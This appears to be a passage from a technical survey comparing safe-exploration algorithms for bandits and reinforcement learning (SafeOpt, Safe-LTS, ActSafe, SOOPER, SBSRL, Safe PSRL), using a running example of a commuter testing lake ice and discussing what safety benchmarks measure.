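If every action has to be safe, the agent can't try an unknown one even occasionally, so it has to work outwards from actions it already knows to be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which does this for bandits whose reward must never fall below a threshold.

Suppose the commuter has a heavy trailer and wants to find the thickest ice along the shore, but must never drive where the ice is thinner than 20 cm. She knows that it is 30 cm thick at the jetty and that the thickness changes by at most 1 cm per metre. The ice must therefore be safe for the first 10 metres. In general, she can count position $x'$ as safe if, for some safe position $x$,

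$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 20$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the least the thickness at $x$ could be, in centimetres, and $L$ is the fastest it can change per metre. If her measurements are exact, she can extend the safe stretch by measuring at its far end each time.

| Position measured | Thickness | Safe as far as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 30 cm | 10 m |
| 10 m | 27 cm | 17 m |
| 17 m | 24 cm | 21 m |
| 21 m | 23 cm | 24 m |
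| 24 m | 24 cm | 28 m |
| 28 m | 27 cm | 35 m |
| 35 m | 34 cm | 49 m |

At 49 metres she finds ice 47 cm thick. An agent that was merely optimistic within the safe stretch would never reach that spot. After the measurement at 17 metres, the farthest safe position is 21 metres, where the ice can be at most 28 cm thick. The ice at the jetty is 30 cm thick, so the agent has no reason to go to 21 metres, and the safe stretch stops growing.

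SafeOpt avoids this by keeping two lists of safe positions. The first contains those that might be the best, and the second contains those where a good measurement could show that other positions are safe too. SafeOpt measures at the most uncertain position on either list. The position at 21 metres can't be the best, but it is on the second list.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt estimates the unknown function with a Gaussian process, a model that gives a prediction and a margin of error at every point. If the function is smooth enough and $L$ is correct, then with high probability every measurement is safe and the agent gets close to the best position it can reach. But if the ice were 19 cm thick at one point along the way, she could never get past it, even if the ice beyond were much thicker. And if a spring made the thickness change by 3 cm per metre, the rule in the table could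 send her onto thin ice on her first step.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which is optimistic within the safe set. On random test functions, Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local peak and did worse on average. On data from spinal stimulation in injured rats, both methods rarely chose a setting that fell below the safety threshold, while an ordinary optimistic algorithm soon did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small flying robot.

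For decision processes, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also adds a state to the set to explore only if the agent can reach it and return from it. An agent following this rule would not drive down a one-way ramp onto the lake, even if the ice at the bottom were known to be thick.

### Sampling the reward but not the risk

Posterior sampling can use a safe set as well. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, study linear bandits in which an action's reward and its cost are sums of the same features with different unknown weights. If the agent drew both sets of weights at random, it might draw cost weights that make a dangerous action look safe. Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, draws only the reward weights. It allows an action $x$ only if

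$$x^\top \hat\mu + \beta\,\|x\| \le C$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimate of the cost weights, $C$ is the limit and $\beta\|x\|$ is a margin that is wider for actions unlike those tried so far. This is the same as requiring the action to be safe under every plausible set of cost weights. The agent then takes the allowed action with the highest reward under its draw.

With high probability, every action Safe-LTS takes, from the first round on, has an average harm within the limit. Its regret over $T$ rounds with $d$ features is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, the same as for widened posterior sampling without a constraint. The learner can start safely because the setting includes an action of size zero, which causes no harm.

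The best action may be outside the allowed set at first, so the proof uses a wider spread of reward draws to compensate. If the limit, the largest action and the largest possible weights all have size 1, the required spread triples. Widening the posterior made the commuter more likely to drive onto the frozen lake, but it doesn't add that kind of risk here because the safety check doesn't depend on the draw.

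Moradipari and colleagues report that the randomness enlarged the safe set faster than optimistic algorithms did. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) reports a similar advantage in a setting where each action must earn a fixed share of a baseline's expected reward. These results depend on linearity. The maximum of a linear reward lies on the edge of the allowed set, so an agent that seeks reward also tests the edge. With the trailer, the edge offered less reward than the jetty, so an agent seeking only reward would have stayed near the jetty.

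### Exploring first and earning later

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) applies safe-set expansion to whole policies in environments with continuous states, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The paper notes that optimism and posterior sampling are designed to find reward, not to enlarge the safe set.

ActSafe works in two phases. In the first, it ignores reward and considers only policies that meet the limit under every plausible hypothesis. It picks the one expected to visit the states and actions where its model is most uncertain. The new data narrow the margins, so more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, the second phase begins, and the agent seeks reward within the enlarged set.

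The theorem assumes a smooth environment, Gaussian noise and at least one policy known to be safe. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode stays within the limit and the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one that expansion can reach. For episodes of $T$ steps, the number of episodes the proof requires grows at least as fast as $T^6/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling $T$ multiplies that number by at least 64.

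In practice, ten episodes were enough to learn a pendulum task and a cart-pole task, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring. A version that checked safety only under the average model incurred some, as did OPAX, an algorithm that explores without constraints. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either because it was more cautious.

For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The networks start untrained, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, it violated the safety limits much less than the other methods did on simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, but an agent learning on a real lake could make the fatal crossing during it.

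### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that an agent that expands first may get almost no reward until that phase ends. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores and seeks reward at the same time, and hands control to a cautious policy when the risk becomes too high. The cautious policy can come from a simulator or from offline learning.

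Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy afterwards. It takes the action only if the sum is below the limit. On the lake, the cautious policy is to turn back and take the road. Before each new stretch of ice, the commuter considers how much harm could come from driving that stretch and then turning back. As she learns more about the ice, she can go farther before the sum reaches the limit. If loud cracks count as costs, one crack can make her turn back at once, whereas an agent using PSRL follows its plan until the day ends.

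Between episodes, SOOPER plans in a simulation based on its model of the environment. A simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to prefer routes that don't trigger the cautious policy. A bonus for uncertainty makes it explore and enlarges the set of policies it can safely use.

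Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the limit on expected cost. They also prove that total regret, which includes the reward lost during learning, grows more slowly than the number of episodes when the environment is smooth enough. The cautious policy must meet the limit under every hypothesis plausible at the start and must be at least as safe as the best policy from every state. The second condition is demanding because it includes states that only an exploring agent would visit.

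In five simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the cautious policy was trained on, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and performed at least as well as every other method that did. SOOPER also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five runs, it kept within the cost limit while learning and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

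### One draw, the best draw or the worst

Finding the worst case over all plausible hypotheses is usually impractical because there are infinitely many. An agent can instead draw $M$ hypotheses $h_1, \dots, h_M$ at random. Using a single draw gives posterior sampling. With several draws, the agent can be optimistic by choosing the policy with the highest value under any of them, much as OPSRL does, or pessimistic by choosing the policy whose lowest value across them is highest.

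The table shows how likely the commuter is to cross on the first day if thin ice is a trap and she believes the ice is either thick or thin.

| Use of the draws | Thick ice has probability 0.1 | Thick ice has probability 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Best of 10 | 0.65 | above 0.999 |
| Worst of 10 | below 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Best of 100 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Worst of 100 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |

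More posterior draws make the optimist bolder and the pessimist more careful. The pessimist can still miss an unlikely danger, as a small ensemble can. If thin ice has probability 0.001, the pessimist needs 2,995 draws for a 95% chance that at least one includes it.

An agent can also use the draws differently for reward and harm. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, judge reward by the average model but require the policy to be safe under every draw:

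$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,\bar h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi,h_m) \le d - \Delta \;\text{ for every } m$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average model, and $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the true environment and the draw closest to it. The algorithm, SBSRL, makes its draws once, before learning starts, then adjusts each one to stay within the margins the data allow.

A second constraint makes the agent explore. Each policy must take the agent through at least a set amount of uncertainty, so the agent gives up reward only when the most rewarding safe policy would provide too little information. Once no safe policy can do this, exploration ends and the agent uses the best safe policy it has found.

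### How many draws safety needs

The safety theorem is that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the true expected cost is within the limit in every episode. It requires Gaussian noise, a true environment that differs from a known starting model by a smooth function of size at most $B$, and at least one policy that stays below the limit by a margin under every environment the starting model allows.

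The proof works by making sure that at least one draw is within a small distance $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. If $k$ numbers describe the state, a sufficient number of draws is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-k\left(B^2/2 + \varphi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

where $\varphi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $\delta$ at 0.05, $B$ at 1 and $\varphi$ at 3, this is about 3,300 draws for two state variables and 3.6 million for four. If the starting model is less accurate and $B$ is 2, the figure for two variables rises to about 66,000.

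The required closeness is also extreme, because small errors in a model add up over an episode. The allowance is

$$\Delta = \zeta \sqrt{k}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

for episodes of $T$ steps, costs of at most $C_{\max}$ per step and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With 100 steps, four state variables, costs of up to 1 and noise of 0.1, keeping $\Delta$ down to 0.1 requires a draw within 0.0000005 of the truth. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer draws gave safe policies in practice.

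With stronger smoothness assumptions, they also prove that the algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. As with SafeOpt, the policy is guaranteed to be nearly optimal only among those that the agent can reach from its safe start through a continuous series of safe policies.

### Why the average model is not enough

Suppose the commuter's car needs ice 15 cm thick, and half of her draws give a thickness of 30 cm and half give 10 cm. The average is 20 cm, so a safety check based on the average model would allow the crossing, even though the ice breaks in half the draws.

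Vignola and colleagues tested this difference. On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL came close to the best possible reward and met the safety limit in every episode of all five runs. A version that applied the limit only to the average model violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that ignored reward while exploring for the first three or five episodes.

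They then used an ensemble of neural networks on a real race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to drive around tyres to a goal. Delays in the controls and sensors made this difficult, so each observation combined recent measurements into 45 numbers. The agent started from recorded drives of the real car because it had no other way to know which policies were safe. Over three runs, it improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit, while the version that checked only an average estimate had higher costs during training.

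This test measured harm by the energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres, so the limit applied to how hard it hit them on average. The car was also reset between attempts, and learning without resets remains an open problem for both SBSRL and SOOPER.

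## Which rule does less harm in experiments?

In the lake examples, an optimistic agent drives onto the ice first, a posterior-sampling agent does so later, and a pessimistic agent stays on the road. Experiments show that planning for the worst case reduces harm, but it is still mostly unclear whether sampling is safer than optimism, because most tests give the two rules different safeguards or measure harm in a way that leaves out traps.

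### A gridworld with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested posterior sampling, BayesExp, Inq and Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid where a single step can be fatal. Each cell holds a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that enters a trap gets a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers, which give a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, are as common as traps but at least five moves from the start. At first, every agent considers each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap.

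Over 20 runs, posterior sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into traps. Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, avoided the traps and earned more reward than the other three agents and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

The route to a dispenser crosses at least four other cells. An agent that can't tell where the traps are crosses four cells safely with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%. A posterior sampling agent draws a complete map from its posterior and avoids the traps on it, but until the agent has explored, their locations are unrelated to those of the real traps.

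The mentor may not be the only reason Mentee was safe. When it isn't deferring, Mentee maximises expected reward, and under its prior a step into an unknown cell has an expected reward of 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 30, or about −7.3. Even without a mentor, it should therefore have avoided the traps by standing still, but it would have earned nothing. The mentor let it find the dispensers safely.

This mentor was also unusually reliable. It knew where all the traps were and otherwise moved at random, so the test doesn't show how Mentee performs with a mentor who makes mistakes. The 20 runs shared one random seed, though Cohen and colleagues got similar results with several other seeds.

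The experiment didn't include an optimistic agent. The paper points out that optimistic rules based on confidence bounds have no obvious extension to environments without a finite set of observable states, but this grid has one, so R-MAX could run on it. R-MAX assigns the maximum reward to anything unknown, so it would keep entering new cells, and on average the fifth new cell would be a trap. Without such a run, the experiment can't show whether a posterior sampling agent survives longer than an optimistic one.

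### Optimism and sampling with a limit on cost

*An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) compares three algorithms based on optimism with two based on posterior sampling, using constrained decision processes.

| Algorithm | Reward estimate | Cost estimate | Where actions lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUCRLOptimistic | Raised | Lowered | Average of the data |
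| CUCRLConservative | Raised | Raised | Average of the data |
| CUCRLTransitions | Average | Average | Most favourable plausible model |
| PSRLTransitions | Average | Average | One random draw |
| PSRLLagrangian | Average | Average | One random draw, with a price on cost instead of a fixed limit |

In two of the three test worlds, a Mars rover has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The short route crosses steep ground and the long route avoids it. On average, less than 20% of the rover's steps may be on steep ground on a 4-by-4 grid, and less than 10% on an 8-by-8 grid, so the best policy mixes the two routes at random.

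All the algorithms eventually found the best policy, and CUCRLOptimistic found it much sooner than the others. CUCRLConservative took longer but stayed within the limit while learning, even though Provodin and colleagues replaced the safe starting policy it was designed for with a random one. They credit no other algorithm with staying within the limit during learning.

The posterior samplers were also slow. Provodin and colleagues attribute this to how many quantities the samplers have to learn, since they need a probability for every pair of states under every action. That is 1,024 numbers on the small grid and 16,384 on the large one, compared with 128 and 512 for the other algorithms. CUCRLTransitions ran only on the small grid because its calculations quickly become impractical.

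In the third world, a box blocks the agent's way. On the quick route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it back out, while a detour leaves the box movable. CUCRLOptimistic and CUCRLConservative settled on the detour after about 600,000 rounds and never improved on it. The posterior samplers took a little longer but found the best policy, which takes the quick route as often as the cost limit allows.

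Provodin and colleagues count this as a success for posterior sampling, which ended with slightly more reward. But optimism did less harm, because the optimistic agent always takes the detour and so never leaves the box in a corner.

The comparison also depends on how the agents estimate costs, not just on the exploration rule. The posterior samplers draw only the model of where actions lead. For costs they use the average observed so far, which by the paper's formula is zero for an action the agent has never tried. They therefore treat untried actions as harmless, just as an optimist would. A sampler that also drew the costs would sometimes expect harm from those actions.

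### A price on harm that starts at zero

*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* compares its algorithm, Safe PSRL, with DOPE, which is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. In each episode, Safe PSRL draws one model and finds the policy with the best reward after subtracting a price for cost. The price depends on a number $\lambda$ that starts at zero and changes after each episode:

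$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + J_c(\pi_k, h_k) + \varepsilon_k - d\big)$$

where $J_c(\pi_k,h_k)$ is the cost that the drawn model predicts for the policy, $d$ is the limit and $\varepsilon_k$ is a safety margin that shrinks over time. The price rises when the predicted cost is above the limit minus the margin.

The task was a video stream like the one Bura and colleagues had used to test DOPE, with a limit of five uses of the fast connection, on average, per ten-step episode. Over 400,000 episodes, Safe PSRL and DOPE both met the limit almost all the time. Safe PSRL lost much less reward because DOPE relied on its known safe policy for a very long time.

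But the first few policies of Safe PSRL broke the limit. Because $\lambda$ starts at zero, the first policy ignores cost, and the algorithm begins to avoid harm only after the first episode. In a video stream, this means some overuse of the fast connection, but a commuter who ignores harm on her first morning may drive onto the ice and drown.

The tested version was also less cautious than the one in the theorem. With the full margin, $\varepsilon_k$ would still be about 4 after 400,000 episodes, which would reduce the limit from 5 to 1. The experimenters therefore multiplied the margin by 0.05.

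Another difficulty with posterior sampling in constrained problems is that the agent may draw a model in which no policy meets the limit. The analysis of Safe PSRL assumes that the prior contains no such model. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives theoretical results on when the drawn problem has a solution.

### Bandits with the same safeguard

Safe linear bandits allow a cleaner comparison, because different exploration rules can share the same safety check. Moradipari and colleagues compared Safe-LTS, their posterior sampler, with two optimistic algorithms that also choose only from actions they estimate to be safe. Safe-LTS always had less regret than the plain optimistic algorithm. The other algorithm was more optimistic because it used wider margins for reward, and it had less regret than Safe-LTS in many problems. These results are about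 regret, and the shared safety check leaves little room for the algorithms to differ in harm.

In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) varied the amount of optimism within one algorithm, R-COLTS. R-COLTS draws weights for both reward and cost, and can make several draws and use the one with the highest predicted reward. With a single draw it is a form of posterior sampling, and each further draw makes it more optimistic.

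Gangrade and Saligrama ran their method 100 times, for 50,000 rounds each, on a problem with nine unknown constraints. A second draw per round greatly reduced regret but slightly increased violations, and a third draw had less effect. This agrees with the lake example, where taking the best of many draws made the agent bolder. Violations probably rose only slightly because the method links the draws, so that weights that make an action look more rewarding also make it look safer. Even a single draw was therefore optimistic in nearly every round.

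Knowing a safe action made a much larger difference. Without one, violations totalled roughly 3,300 over a run, or about 0.07 per round against a limit of 0.27. Another version, S-COLTS, makes the same kind of draw but then shifts its chosen action towards a known safe one until the result is almost certainly safe. A commuter using this method might draw the thick-ice hypothesis, plan to drive 200 metres out, and stop after ten, where she knows the ice will hold. S-COLTS had no violations in 100 runs, and neither did Safe-LTS. Gangrade and Saligrama left out the optimistic algorithms with the same safeguard, mainly because those algorithms take about 18 times as long to run as Safe-LTS.

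An earlier test seems to show that optimism does more harm than sampling. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) compares Safe-LTS, a sampling method, with DOSLB, which is optimistic about both reward and constraints, over 30 runs of 10,000 rounds. Safe-LTS had no violations, but its regret averaged over 7,000. DOSLB had almost no regret, but its violations added up to about 800, an average of 0.08 per round. Most of DOSLB's later violations were tiny, and the total amount by which violations exceeded a tolerance of 0.05 almost stopped growing after about 5,000 rounds.

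However, Safe-LTS uses posterior sampling only for reward. It is pessimistic about cost and starts from a known safe action, while DOSLB is optimistic about cost and has no such action. The test therefore compares pessimism with optimism about cost, and an algorithm that also sampled its cost estimates from the posterior might have done no better than DOSLB.

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) tests optimistic and Bayesian methods for choosing among arms that are plausibly safe. Posterior sampling methods tended to do better on average. Gangrade and Saligrama say the paper also argues that a single posterior draw per round is not enough when safety is uncertain. For example, if the best arm's risk is exactly at the safety limit, about half of all draws will make it look unsafe, however much data the agent has.

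### Changing only the amount of pessimism

The evidence for pessimism about harm is stronger, because two teams have changed only how pessimistic an algorithm is. In experiments by As and colleagues, ActSafe stayed safe while learning, but a version that planned with the average model instead of a pessimistic one did not. When Wendl and colleagues varied the strength of pessimism in SOOPER, more pessimism made the agent keep to the safety limit more reliably but earn less reward.

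These tests show how pessimism affects an agent that starts with a safe policy. They don't show how a pessimist would do without one. The agents could also still explore, because the limit allowed some expected cost.

### What the benchmarks count

Many larger experiments use Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports the usual measures of reward, cost and cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. Its method, Simmer, had much lower cost rates than another method, PID Lagrangian. The two differ in how they regulate cost, so the result has little bearing on the choice between optimism and posterior sampling.

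The standard setting, like the offline benchmarks, has episodes of fixed length, a maximum cost per step and a limit on the expected cost of an episode. This works well for motor wear or light collisions, but it can hide the difference between a minor fault and a disaster.

Suppose a safety limit allows robots to spend an average of 20 steps per episode in hazards. One robot spends 20 steps in a hazard in every episode. Another has a 2% chance per episode of getting stuck in a hazard for 1,000 steps and otherwise avoids hazards. Both average 20 steps, so both meet the limit. If hazards destroyed any robot that entered them, the first robot would never survive an episode, while the second would have a 36% chance of surviving 50 episodes.

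Resets also favour rules that make their mistakes early. A robot that crashes in its first episode starts over in the second, and if it learns quickly, it may do less total harm than a cautious robot that keeps having small collisions. If the first crash were a trap, the robot could not recover.

The box world shows how a benchmark can leave out the harm it was meant to represent. It comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of small test environments, where it tests whether an agent avoids side effects that are "irreversible or difficult to reverse". In the version that Provodin and colleagues used, a box in a corner adds a cost of 1 per step, but only until the agent reaches the goal, when both agent and box return to their starting positions. They also assume that under any fixed policy, the agent ends up moving within the same group of states wherever it started, which rules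 out an environment with both a trap and a route that avoids it.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would run all four rules in a world with a trap and no resets, and record how often and how soon each one enters the trap. *REVERSAL-BENCH* could provide the traps, since it varies the size of the region a robot can't escape.

All the agents would need the same prior, the same planning method and the same help, which in the gridworld means that either all of them have a mentor or none do. The planning method matters because Cohen and colleagues' agents looked only six steps ahead and chose their moves by simulating 1,200 possible futures, so poor planning may have caused some of their mistakes.

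A smaller grid would avoid this problem. On a 3 by 3 grid where entering a cell reveals its contents, there are $9 \times 5^9$, or about 18 million, combinations of the agent's position and what it knows about the cells. A computer could calculate the Bayes-optimal policy exactly, and the other rules could then be compared with it.

The experimenter should vary the size of the loss, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis and whether the agent can see signs of danger from a distance, since all three changed how the rules compared on the lake. Some worlds should also be harmless, because otherwise an agent that never moves would score best.

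The number of runs matters too. If a rule avoids the trap in all of 20 runs, then at the usual 95% confidence level, its true chance of falling in could still be as high as 14%. After 100 clean runs it could still be 3%, and bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. To tell a rule that falls into the trap in 1% of runs from one that does so in 2% would take about 2,300 runs of each.
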